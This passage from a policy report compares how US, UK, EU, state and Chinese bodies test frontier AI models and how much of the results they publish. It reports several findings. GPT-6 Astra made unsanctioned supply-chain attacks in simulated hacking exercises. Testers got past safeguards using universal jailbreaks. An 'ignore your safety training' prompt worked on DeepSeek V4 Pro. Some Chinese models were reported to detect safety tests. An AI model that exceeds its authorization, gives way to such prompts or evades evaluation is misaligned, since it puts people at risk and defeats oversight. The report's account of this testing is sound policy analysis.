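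CAISI published three named assessments in about eight months before the reported pause and three in the six months after it, so the pace, if anything, increased. CAISI also continued to publish on methods. NIST has posted practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to do a task. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027. NIST can publish these documents without revealing how any company's model performed because they cover only how to test and respond.

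The pause most likely applied to American models, or to models that CAISI tests under its agreements, and officials made an exception for Chinese ones. This would fit the July reports, the questions from Congress in August and the Associated Press's account in November. A short general pause that ended in July would fit the July reports but not the later complaints. The Associated Press may also have meant that publication stopped after September, since NIST lists no newer model assessment. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is correct without the text of the instruction.

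Outsiders would hardly have noticed a pause limited to American models, because CAISI had published no separate assessment of an American model for nearly 18 months before June 2026. The pause may have stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish, or it may have made an existing halt official.

### The arguments over secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some test material secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) opposes much of the order but accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Collecting sensitive material in one place is also risky. The Congressional Research Service warns that model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could become a target.

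These reasons, like the ones companies give, justify withholding questions and working attacks much better than they justify hiding the general method. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI described a private test of 30 malicious requests about hacking without printing the requests. It listed the kinds of activity they covered and explained that it had tried 30 public techniques for getting around refusals. The government could describe parts of a classified test in a similar way, perhaps with less detail about the attacks.

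The case for publishing the threshold for a covered model is less clear, because developers who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it. But companies that take part can find out whether their models are covered, and after several models they could probably estimate the threshold. Secrecy may therefore do more to exclude small developers and researchers than to stop large companies from gaming the test. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that the government could restrict dangerous details and still publish its definitions and criteria. This seems right for the definitions and the kinds of test, but less certain for the exact threshold.

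The government's own reports weaken the case for keeping all scores secret. In July, CAISI published hacking scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected cyber defenders because it could build attacks. If those scores were safe to publish, similar scores for a model on general sale probably are too. More specific results can be riskier. For example, a table showing which kinds of network a model could reliably break into might help attackers choose targets.

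Londoño argues for publishing mainly because an evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims about its model. A secret result can help officials and engineers, and may lead to better safeguards, but it can't give the public that second opinion. People also can't tell whether the government approved a model on its merits or because the company had political friends. Publishing scores would not remove every suspicion, since an agency could still choose convenient tests. CAISI reduced that problem in its DeepSeek evaluation by settling on the tests beforehand.

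Some objections to secrecy could be addressed without publishing scores. Hickok complains that the order provides no role for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, and requires no unclassified summaries for Congress. Investigators with security clearances could check whether officials applied the threshold consistently and whether anyone softened a finding, while the results stayed classified. Such reviews would suit the most sensitive tests. They are a weaker substitute for publication where the score itself is harmless, because businesses choosing a model would still have little information.

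The case for hiding that a test took place is the weakest, because NIST has already published a total and Google has announced that it gave the government a model before release. CAISI could publish a list of models, dates and broad risk areas without giving scores or describing attacks. It could leave out unreleased models and any test whose subject would reveal classified intelligence. Outsiders could then calculate what share of its evaluations reached the public, instead of having to choose between estimates of one in 20 and one in eight.

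CAISI depends on companies volunteering their models, and a public list of its tests might make some companies hesitate, since journalists could ask for every result. But several developers already publicize their cooperation, and being left off the list could be embarrassing, so publication might just as easily encourage companies to take part.

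## Reports made to officials in Britain, the European Union and US states

Some test results go only to officials, in written reports. In Britain, a government institute runs its own tests and shares most of its findings with developers and other parts of government. The European Union and California require developers to report on their own testing, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

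### What UK AISI tests and who gets the results

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarizes two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The institute tested how skilled the systems were at hacking, chemistry and biology, and whether they could work for long periods or copy themselves without help. It also attacked their safeguards and studied their effects on people, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

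Some of this work goes beyond question sets to test how much AI models help people with laboratory work. In one experiment, people without scientific training tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used an AI model as for those who had only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also ran studies in which novices carried out difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. It says they can succeed, but it gives no success rates and hopes to release more of these results later.

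Developers sometimes give the AI Security Institute a model before release, or a version with different safeguards from the public one. For hacking tests, the models may have open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). But the institute often can't retrain a model, and it warns that its scores may understate what the models can do.

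UK AISI gives developers private feedback. It said in 2024 that it does not guarantee the feedback's accuracy, does not declare any model safe, and leaves the release decision to the company. The most useful feedback is probably about weaknesses in safeguards. Beaumont (2025), writing as the institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of these weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request.

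Other recipients include national security bodies and foreign governments' testers, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until the Trends Report came out. Limited publication was the policy from the start. In 2024 the institute planned to publish only "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also kept its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests.

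### More than 30 systems and five names

The institute does not name the model or company behind any result in the Trends Report. It says the report is meant to show general trends, not to compare developers. Many of the charts have a line showing the best score any model had reached by each date, so a model that scores below the record does not change the line. The charts also use the models' release dates, from which a well-informed reader could probably guess some of the names.

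Leaving out developers' names can make a result hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but had to invent a new attack to break the second, which took more than seven hours. If one company made both systems, its safeguards improved greatly in six months, but if different companies made them, the second system's developer may always have taken more care. The latter is plausible because the institute found large differences between developers even among recent models.

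Someone choosing between two chatbots would also like to know which one's safeguards testers bypassed in ten minutes. The institute depends on developers' goodwill, which is a fair reason not to name the chatbot. Security is a weaker reason, because attackers could already find the method that worked.

UK AISI does name some of the models it has tested in its blog posts. The titles and summaries on its list of posts up to the end of 2025 name five: OpenAI's o1 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. That is fewer than one in six of the systems it had tested by then. This share is a minimum because some posts name other models in the body text. A named model may also have gone through many tests that the institute never published.

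Between January and late October 2026, the titles and summaries named seven more models. Three were Chinese, including Kimi K3, which the institute tested jointly with CAISI. The other four were the American models Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A paper in December named two more from OpenAI, bringing the total to 14. The institute seems to be naming models more often, but the figure of "more than 30" dates from 2025, so it can't be used to calculate a share for 2026.

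Some of these results are unflattering. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in simulated hacking exercises, with some of the model's protections turned off. The model made unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported this publicly on September 28, after the model had gone on sale. Customers therefore learned of the finding later than OpenAI could have, but the report did name the model.

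*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's cyber team, describes a harder test. The team built a simulated company network, had its security design reviewed, and left no deliberate way in. Both models broke in when run with their cyber safeguards disabled.

CAISI has published no separate assessment of an American model since 2024, so in 2026 Britain was a much better source of government test results on American models. But Britain depends on American companies for access to the models.

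### The September 2026 access dispute

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to UK AISI for testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report, said this was a first for an Anthropic model and that similar American organizations got access. Britain's Cabinet Office responded that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week.

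On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly among the officials who stopped CAISI's public reports. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This policy could be consistent with Britain's early test of GPT-6 Astra, since US agencies may have tested the model even earlier.

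The evidence for the request is good but mostly anonymous. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it had said that only a set of US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This fits the reported request, though Anthropic did not say that anyone had told it to exclude British testers. It is less clear which other models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on September 22, but neither company had confirmed this.

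The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that President Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

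Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The delay for Mythos 5.1 had already begun by September 1, so it lasted at least 40 days. The December paper suggests that cooperation with OpenAI has continued, because ordinary customers can't get GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled.

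A longer delay for a US review could reduce what the public learns, though a short one would not necessarily do so. During a longer delay, the American government might test a model and publish nothing, while Britain, which might have published something, would not have the model. UK AISI has no legal power to demand the model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would require legislation.

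They also suggest that the institute rely less on early access and help build a British industry of private testing firms. This would make British testing less vulnerable to a decision in Washington, but it might not make more results public, since private testers' contracts can also restrict publication.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers themselves to test general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The tests must include simulated attacks, and developers must reduce any serious risks they find. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They must also keep technical documentation that includes their test results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

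The Act does not require developers to publish those results. The main document they must publish is a summary of the data used to train the model, which does not cover safety test results.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

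Developers that sign the safety chapter write two kinds of document for the AI Office. A safety and security framework explains in advance how the company will assess serious risks and which risks it will not accept. A model report applies the framework to a particular model, describing the tests and their results, explaining why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and including any available reports from outside testers. Developers should normally submit the model report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the full one within 15 working days.

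The model report also has to include at least five random samples of the questions and answers from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three public reports they scored in 2025, so the AI Office should know much more than the public about the questions and answers. Random samples are harder to manipulate than chosen ones, because a company can't pick the answers that make its model look safe.

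The AI Office gets these documents unredacted, unless a national security law requires redactions. That exception could affect American developers if US agencies classify their findings about a model's hacking skills.

Signatories to the Code agree to publish shortened versions of the two documents only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything whose release would weaken their safeguards. A published model summary should describe the risk assessment results, but only at a high level. The system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish probably contain more than this, so the Code's public requirement may make the most difference for developers that publish very little.

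Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. As of late 2026, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

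### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California requires developers to publish more than the EU does. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that involves certain dangers, such as weapons or cyberattacks, and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

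When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, with their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report has to cover only the assessments the company carries out under its own framework, not other tests it ran, so a company that writes a narrow framework will have less to report.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which is often impossible with a system card. But "trade secrets" is a broad category, and companies initially decide what it covers.

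Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, about every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. System cards mostly leave out this internal use. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

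California's public records law normally lets people request state documents, but SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and the assessments of internal use. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents with the companies' identities removed. It has no duty to summarize the assessments, so the public may never learn their results.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives companies a reason to publish accurate information, though it could also encourage their lawyers to keep that information vague.

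New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks, with some redactions, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

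The federal government has opposed state AI laws of this kind. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order did not suspend either law, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. The administration's new AI task force said on October 9, 2026, that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal report in place of its own, but only for incidents. Replacing the whole law with a federal rule on incidents would remove the duty to publish test results.

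### How the four regimes compare

| | Who tests | Who sees the full result | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | UK AISI; developers and parts of government receive findings | Pooled trends and some reports on named models |
| European Union | Developers and outside testers; the AI Office can also test | The developer; the AI Office gets a detailed report | A summary, where the Code requires one |
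| California | Developers and any outside testers they use | The developer; the state gets summaries on internal use | Frameworks and results for released models, with redactions |
| New York (from 2027) | Developers and any outside testers they use | The developer; the state gets incident reports | Frameworks and other safety disclosures, with redactions |

Of the officials in the table, only the British routinely see full results, because they run the tests themselves. The others depend largely on what developers report, although the AI Office can ask for more samples or do its own testing if a report looks doubtful.

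None of the four requires anyone to publish a list of all the tests behind a model. The AI Act could still help outsiders estimate how much they are missing, because it requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that carry systemic risk. Developers must test every model on that list, so outsiders could count how many have public safety results. This would show which models had no published results, though not how many tests a company left out.

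## Company and state testing in China

In China, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and clear a safety check before it opens the service to the public. The CAC has approved many services and periodically publishes their names, but not their test results.

### The filing before launch

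The filing rule covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include most public chatbots. The developer does much of the testing itself. Nick Corvino describes the main requirements in *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* (ChinaTalk, March 2026). The developer must write a safety assessment of more than 100 pages, covering its security measures and the sources of its training data. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 terms for the service to block, across 31 categories of risk such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination.

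The developer then tests the model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, according to the Wall Street Journal. The model must not call Taiwan an independent country, for example, or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The bank also includes ordinary questions that the model should answer, so a model that refused everything would fail.

Provincial regulators review the filing and try out the model, and the CAC's national office does its own checks. A student startup faces the same requirements as Alibaba. The review takes two to five months. A rejected company may have to start again, which could delay the launch by up to a year.

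Corvino posed as one of these startups and asked for help from vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One offered to write all the filing materials in 15 working days while the startup worked on the model, with a full refund if the regulator rejected the filing. At least some safety assessments are therefore written by contractors who keep their fee only if the filing succeeds. The tests may still be useful, since officials can question the model themselves, but readers would need to treat the written assessments with caution even if the CAC published them.

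A technical standard by TC260, a committee of China's national standards body, sets the subjects of these tests. IAPS found that the standard covers bias, privacy violations and political control of a model's output. An early draft also mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. When TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft of the new standard left those risks out. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, by the human rights group HRIC, cites a study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

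TC260 has also published a risk management framework that discusses catastrophic risks such as biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control over advanced AI. That framework is voluntary, but a company has to pass the content-security tests to launch its product.

### What the registry shows

The research firm Trivium counted 3,739 generative AI tools in the registry in mid-2025, according to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI. By March 2026 the registry had more than 6,000 entries. These totals are probably not comparable with the 302 chatbots and image generators that the government had registered by the end of 2024, because the larger list counts individual tools and algorithms. Alibaba alone has 67 entries, Huawei has ten and DeepSeek has three.

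The number of entries is also a poor guide to how many models regulators have examined in depth. Many companies build products on an open-weight model that has already cleared review, which reduces the work for each new filing. Some local governments encourage filings by offering subsidies or computing credits only to registered companies.

Even so, the registry contains information that other countries lack. Kendra Schaefer, who analyzed it for Trivium, asked readers to imagine having "a definitive list of all public-facing generative algorithms operating in the US". Researchers can use the registry to see which companies offer AI products to the Chinese public, including many that have never published a paper.

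The registry lists only approved products, whereas a medical trial register records tests. Suppose regulators rejected 500 applications last year because the models gave dangerous instructions. The registry would include none of those rejections, nor the number of attempts an approved company had needed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether a model passed easily or narrowly.

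### The state-affiliated testers

Several state-affiliated bodies test models outside the filing process. CAICT, the research body under the industry ministry, publishes results most regularly. It has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which helps bring companies into CAICT's tests. The AIIA also runs some of its own tests. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread rapidly through China in early 2026, the AIIA began security tests of the cloud platforms that hosted it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

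Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. Paul Triolo, who contributed to the conference account by Graylin and colleagues, thinks it may be the most technically capable tester in China, because people who build advanced models learn how those models fail. Building models also gives the laboratory a conflict of interest, since it might have to evaluate its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a product.

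Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had also started building a benchmark for data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The industry ministry is involved in the state-led project. Both problems are practical concerns for businesses, but testing for them does not show whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

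The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's equivalent of UK AISI, but its name may mislead readers who expect it to test models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

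Some of CnAISDA's members do test models, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from checking for output that the government considers harmful to China's image to checking whether a model could give advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. A search only for reports under CnAISDA's name would miss these evaluations.

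The CAC can stop a launch but focuses on content, while the institutions with more experience testing for catastrophic risks seem to lack that power. The United States has a related problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that several American agencies have useful expertise or authority, but none is clearly in charge of both evaluating models and deciding whether they can be released.

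The gap in China could narrow if people from the testing institutions rewrite the rules. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a CAICT official among the vice-chairs. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. TC260's published priorities for the year included AI agents, safety guardrails and data protection, but had no separate item on biological or chemical weapons.

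### CAICT's tests in 2025 and 2026

CAICT launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. The original version covered some unusual subjects, such as whether a model showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity", but later rounds were narrower.

| Period | What CAICT tested | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Resistance of 16 models to attacks such as prompt injection | Scores without company names |
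| Early 2025 | Hallucinations | Results on hallucinations only |
| July 2025 | Security of 15 coding models | Results in July, with the full set in November |
| Early 2026 | AI agents that run on users' devices | General findings |
| June and July 2026 | Coding models, smartphones, agents and other products | Certificates and results promised |

The 2025 coding test is the most informative for readers interested in dangerous capabilities. CAICT tested nine open-source models from Alibaba, four from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. It looked at accidental problems, such as faulty code, and at misuse, such as writing malware. The models had to write programs from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what code did.

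CAICT first released results in July 2025. It published the full set on November 24 in a 58-page report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. When the models wrote programs from a description, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. Against more advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted malicious requests to rewrite code 53.7% of the time.

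CAICT, a body under a Chinese ministry, published unflattering results about three of China's leading developers but anonymized most of the results. Eleven of the 15 models were medium or high risk. DeepSeek and Z.ai supplied only six of the 15, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. The counts alone don't show which company made the two riskiest models.

Anonymity is also a problem elsewhere in the report. According to ChinAI (2026), CAICT said that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to coax it into misbehaving. A 200% increase could take a model from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, so the figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the technology company Ant Group. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which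 CAICT described as a new kind of content-security risk.

The November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. The report gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority on the grounds that it would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. It also acknowledged that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

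CAICT broadened the benchmark in February 2026. Version 2.0 covers deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, and risks in particular industries and in AI agents. Concordia AI considers this the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of it. In early results, agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. Adding loss of control to the benchmark commits CAICT to very little until it tests models for that risk, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would run those tests or publish the results.

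For the mid-2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register. A company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away, and a certificate is more useful to companies that do well. This could produce outcome bias before anyone runs a test. The 2025 coding test may have been less vulnerable to this because anyone could download the models, so CAICT could test them without the developers' cooperation.

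### What developers disclose about dangerous capabilities

Chinese developers disclose very little about dangerous-capability evaluations. SemiAnalysis found few published safety results, and those did not necessarily cover dangerous capabilities. According to China Economic Review, the nine companies SemiAnalysis reviewed included Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, so a lack of staff at small firms can't explain the shortage.

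Disclosure varies among the companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of AI developers, found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. DeepSeek received one of three failing grades, and the other two went to an American and a European company. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), found major gaps in how Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed their risk assessments, and the same gaps at xAI and Meta. Chinese companies therefore disclose less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not less than all American companies.

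Z.ai makes one of the clearest statements from a Chinese developer in the appendix to a longer document, where it is easy to overlook. It says that it uses services from NetEase, a Chinese internet company, to assess dangerous capabilities before it releases a model. This is direct evidence that at least one leading developer commissions such tests, but much weaker evidence about their quality. Corvino notes that companies such as NetEase often built their AI safety services by extending older cybersecurity products, and a firm that is good at finding malicious links may know little about pathogens. Readers would need the test questions, or at least the subjects and thresholds, to know whether Z.ai's tests resemble those in an Anthropic system card.

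Other developers may use outside testers without disclosing the results. SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI, a company whose services include adversarial testing and work on loss of control. RealAI would not tell Corvino how many customers it had. BotSmart sells help with government filings together with tests of "ideological alignment". China therefore has a market for safety testing, but it is unclear what the customers are buying.

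Few of these arrangements have led to a public report, although Concordia AI published the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned in November 2026. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries promised to explain how they would manage severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept this promise, and that compliance was patchy around the world.

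Safety research in China is easier to follow than company or state testing. Concordia AI released *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* on July 14, along with an interactive website. EconoTimes, citing the report, described a rise in papers, but this is only indirect evidence of what developers test because universities dominate the research.

Developers appear to be paying more attention to serious risks. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI reported on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and efforts to curb the use of Moonshot's Kimi models for cyber offense. A company that releases a model in stages has probably considered what could go wrong, but without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether that decision followed months of testing or a single meeting.

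### What content tests can and cannot show

China's filing system requires extensive testing. If each of 6,000 filings had involved 20,000 questions, developers would have asked their models 120 million questions. All of them could be about politics, discrimination and similar subjects, with none testing whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent.

Content-security testing can reduce serious harm. A chatbot that passes the tests on violent content may also refuse to give instructions for a bomb. But the tests cover a finished service with its safeguards on, so they don't show what the model could do without those safeguards.

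The difference is especially important in China because so many of its leading models are open-weight. The company's list of 10,000 blocked terms runs on its own servers, so a downloaded model has only its built-in refusals, which can be removed. A model that passed every question in the filing could therefore give dangerous help a few weeks later, if it already had the knowledge.

Tests for catastrophic risks may take place in China even though few English-language reports describe them. Even specialists who read Chinese can miss results. In mid-2025 Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks and concluded that CAICT's was shrinking, because its latest update covered only hallucinations. He repeated the point in a later issue of ChinAI, after CAICT had released its results on coding models. In March 2026 he wrote that he had missed those results and had been wrong.

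His original impression was partly right, since Concordia AI also found that CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations and coding security. But he is a scholar who translates Chinese AI documents for a living, and he still overlooked tests of 15 models, so someone searching in English could easily miss many more.

Chinese institutions also test for catastrophic risks and publish the results. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks. Researchers at the laboratory also assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of roughly 100 pages. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the report's topics and results were similar to those of Western researchers. Chinese companies may still seldom run such tests before launch, since an outside report on existing models doesn't show what developers did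 before releasing them.

Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has said that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models. She said the system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Her description suggests that a developer could skip red-teaming without breaking a rule, or could report a worrying result to officials without the result ever being published.

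### Neglect or poor visibility

Some observers read this record as neglect. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, whatever their own concerns. It also asks why a country with so many AI rules trails the United States in protecting models against misuse, and urges outsiders to judge China by observable results rather than be mesmerized by its regulations and promises.

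Alvin Wang Graylin reached a similar view after the July 2026 conference. His contacts close to the regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information. He found that developers paid comparatively little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Corvino adds that regulators have not reacted much when leading Chinese companies have done poorly on tests of such risks.

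Triolo attended the same conference and was more impressed. He thinks foreigners spent too long looking for a single Chinese institute like Britain's and overlooked a network of laboratories, standards bodies and universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds many of the technical tools for testing, while institutions in Beijing work on which risks to test for. One Beijing institution has developed ForesightSafety Bench, a benchmark that covers catastrophic risks. Triolo also thought President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety at the conference marked a real change.

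Graylin and Triolo were partly describing different groups. Graylin's evidence is mostly about companies and regulators, while Triolo's is mostly about researchers and state-backed institutions. China could have a growing community of capable testers even if its companies rarely let them examine a model before launch. Triolo's own doubts about Shanghai AI Laboratory's authority fit this explanation.

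Several developers also told Graylin that their testing is weak because American restrictions on chip exports leave them short of computing power, with less available for safety. This is plausible for large automated tests, but the developers have a motive to say it because they want the restrictions lifted. A shortage of computing power also doesn't explain why a company would not disclose tests it had already run.

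The evidence that China neglects testing for biological weapons risks is stronger for its published rules than for its companies. A general requirement to run such tests would be hard to keep secret, because thousands of filers and their vendors would have to know about it. Its absence from the public rules is therefore good evidence that ordinary filings don't require these tests. Officials could still have a private arrangement with a few leading developers, much as the American government does.

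The companies' silence is weaker evidence, because developers that seldom publish any safety results would probably say nothing about dangerous-capability evaluations even if they had run them. Their silence still deserves criticism, since customers and foreign governments have to make decisions without the information, but it doesn't show whether the companies ran these evaluations before launch.

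Chinese regulators may also be starting to look beyond content, which would make descriptions of them as interested only in content outdated. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, and that TC260 had issued a third version of its safety governance framework. Warnings and frameworks are not required tests, however, and CAICT's experience suggests that tests may come well after such documents.

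Outsiders can find out some of this without waiting for Chinese companies to publish, because they can download many of the models and measure their safeguards directly, as CAISI has done. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes Neo Research as one of the few independent laboratories that do this systematically. Neo found that a three-year-old attack, a prompt that tells the model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The result doesn't show which tests the three companies ran, but if DeepSeek tried this well-known attack before launch, it either missed the weakness or released the model without fixing it.

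## Cases in which unpublished testing became known

Readers can't tell from a gap in the public record what the missing results would show. Occasionally some of these results become public because a product fails, an outside reviewer reads a company's files, or the tester later decides to publish. Readers can then compare what they knew before with what the tester knew.

These cases are a selected sample. When customers notice a failure, the company has to explain its testing, so failures are overrepresented. A company that invites a reviewer in probably expects a reasonably good result. The number of cases that made a tester look worse is therefore weak evidence about unpublished tests in general. But a single case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that companies keep quiet only about tests that would embarrass them. For example, when Z.ai mentioned in an appendix that it uses NetEase's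 services to test for dangerous capabilities, it looked more careful than its published results had suggested.

### The GPT-4o update

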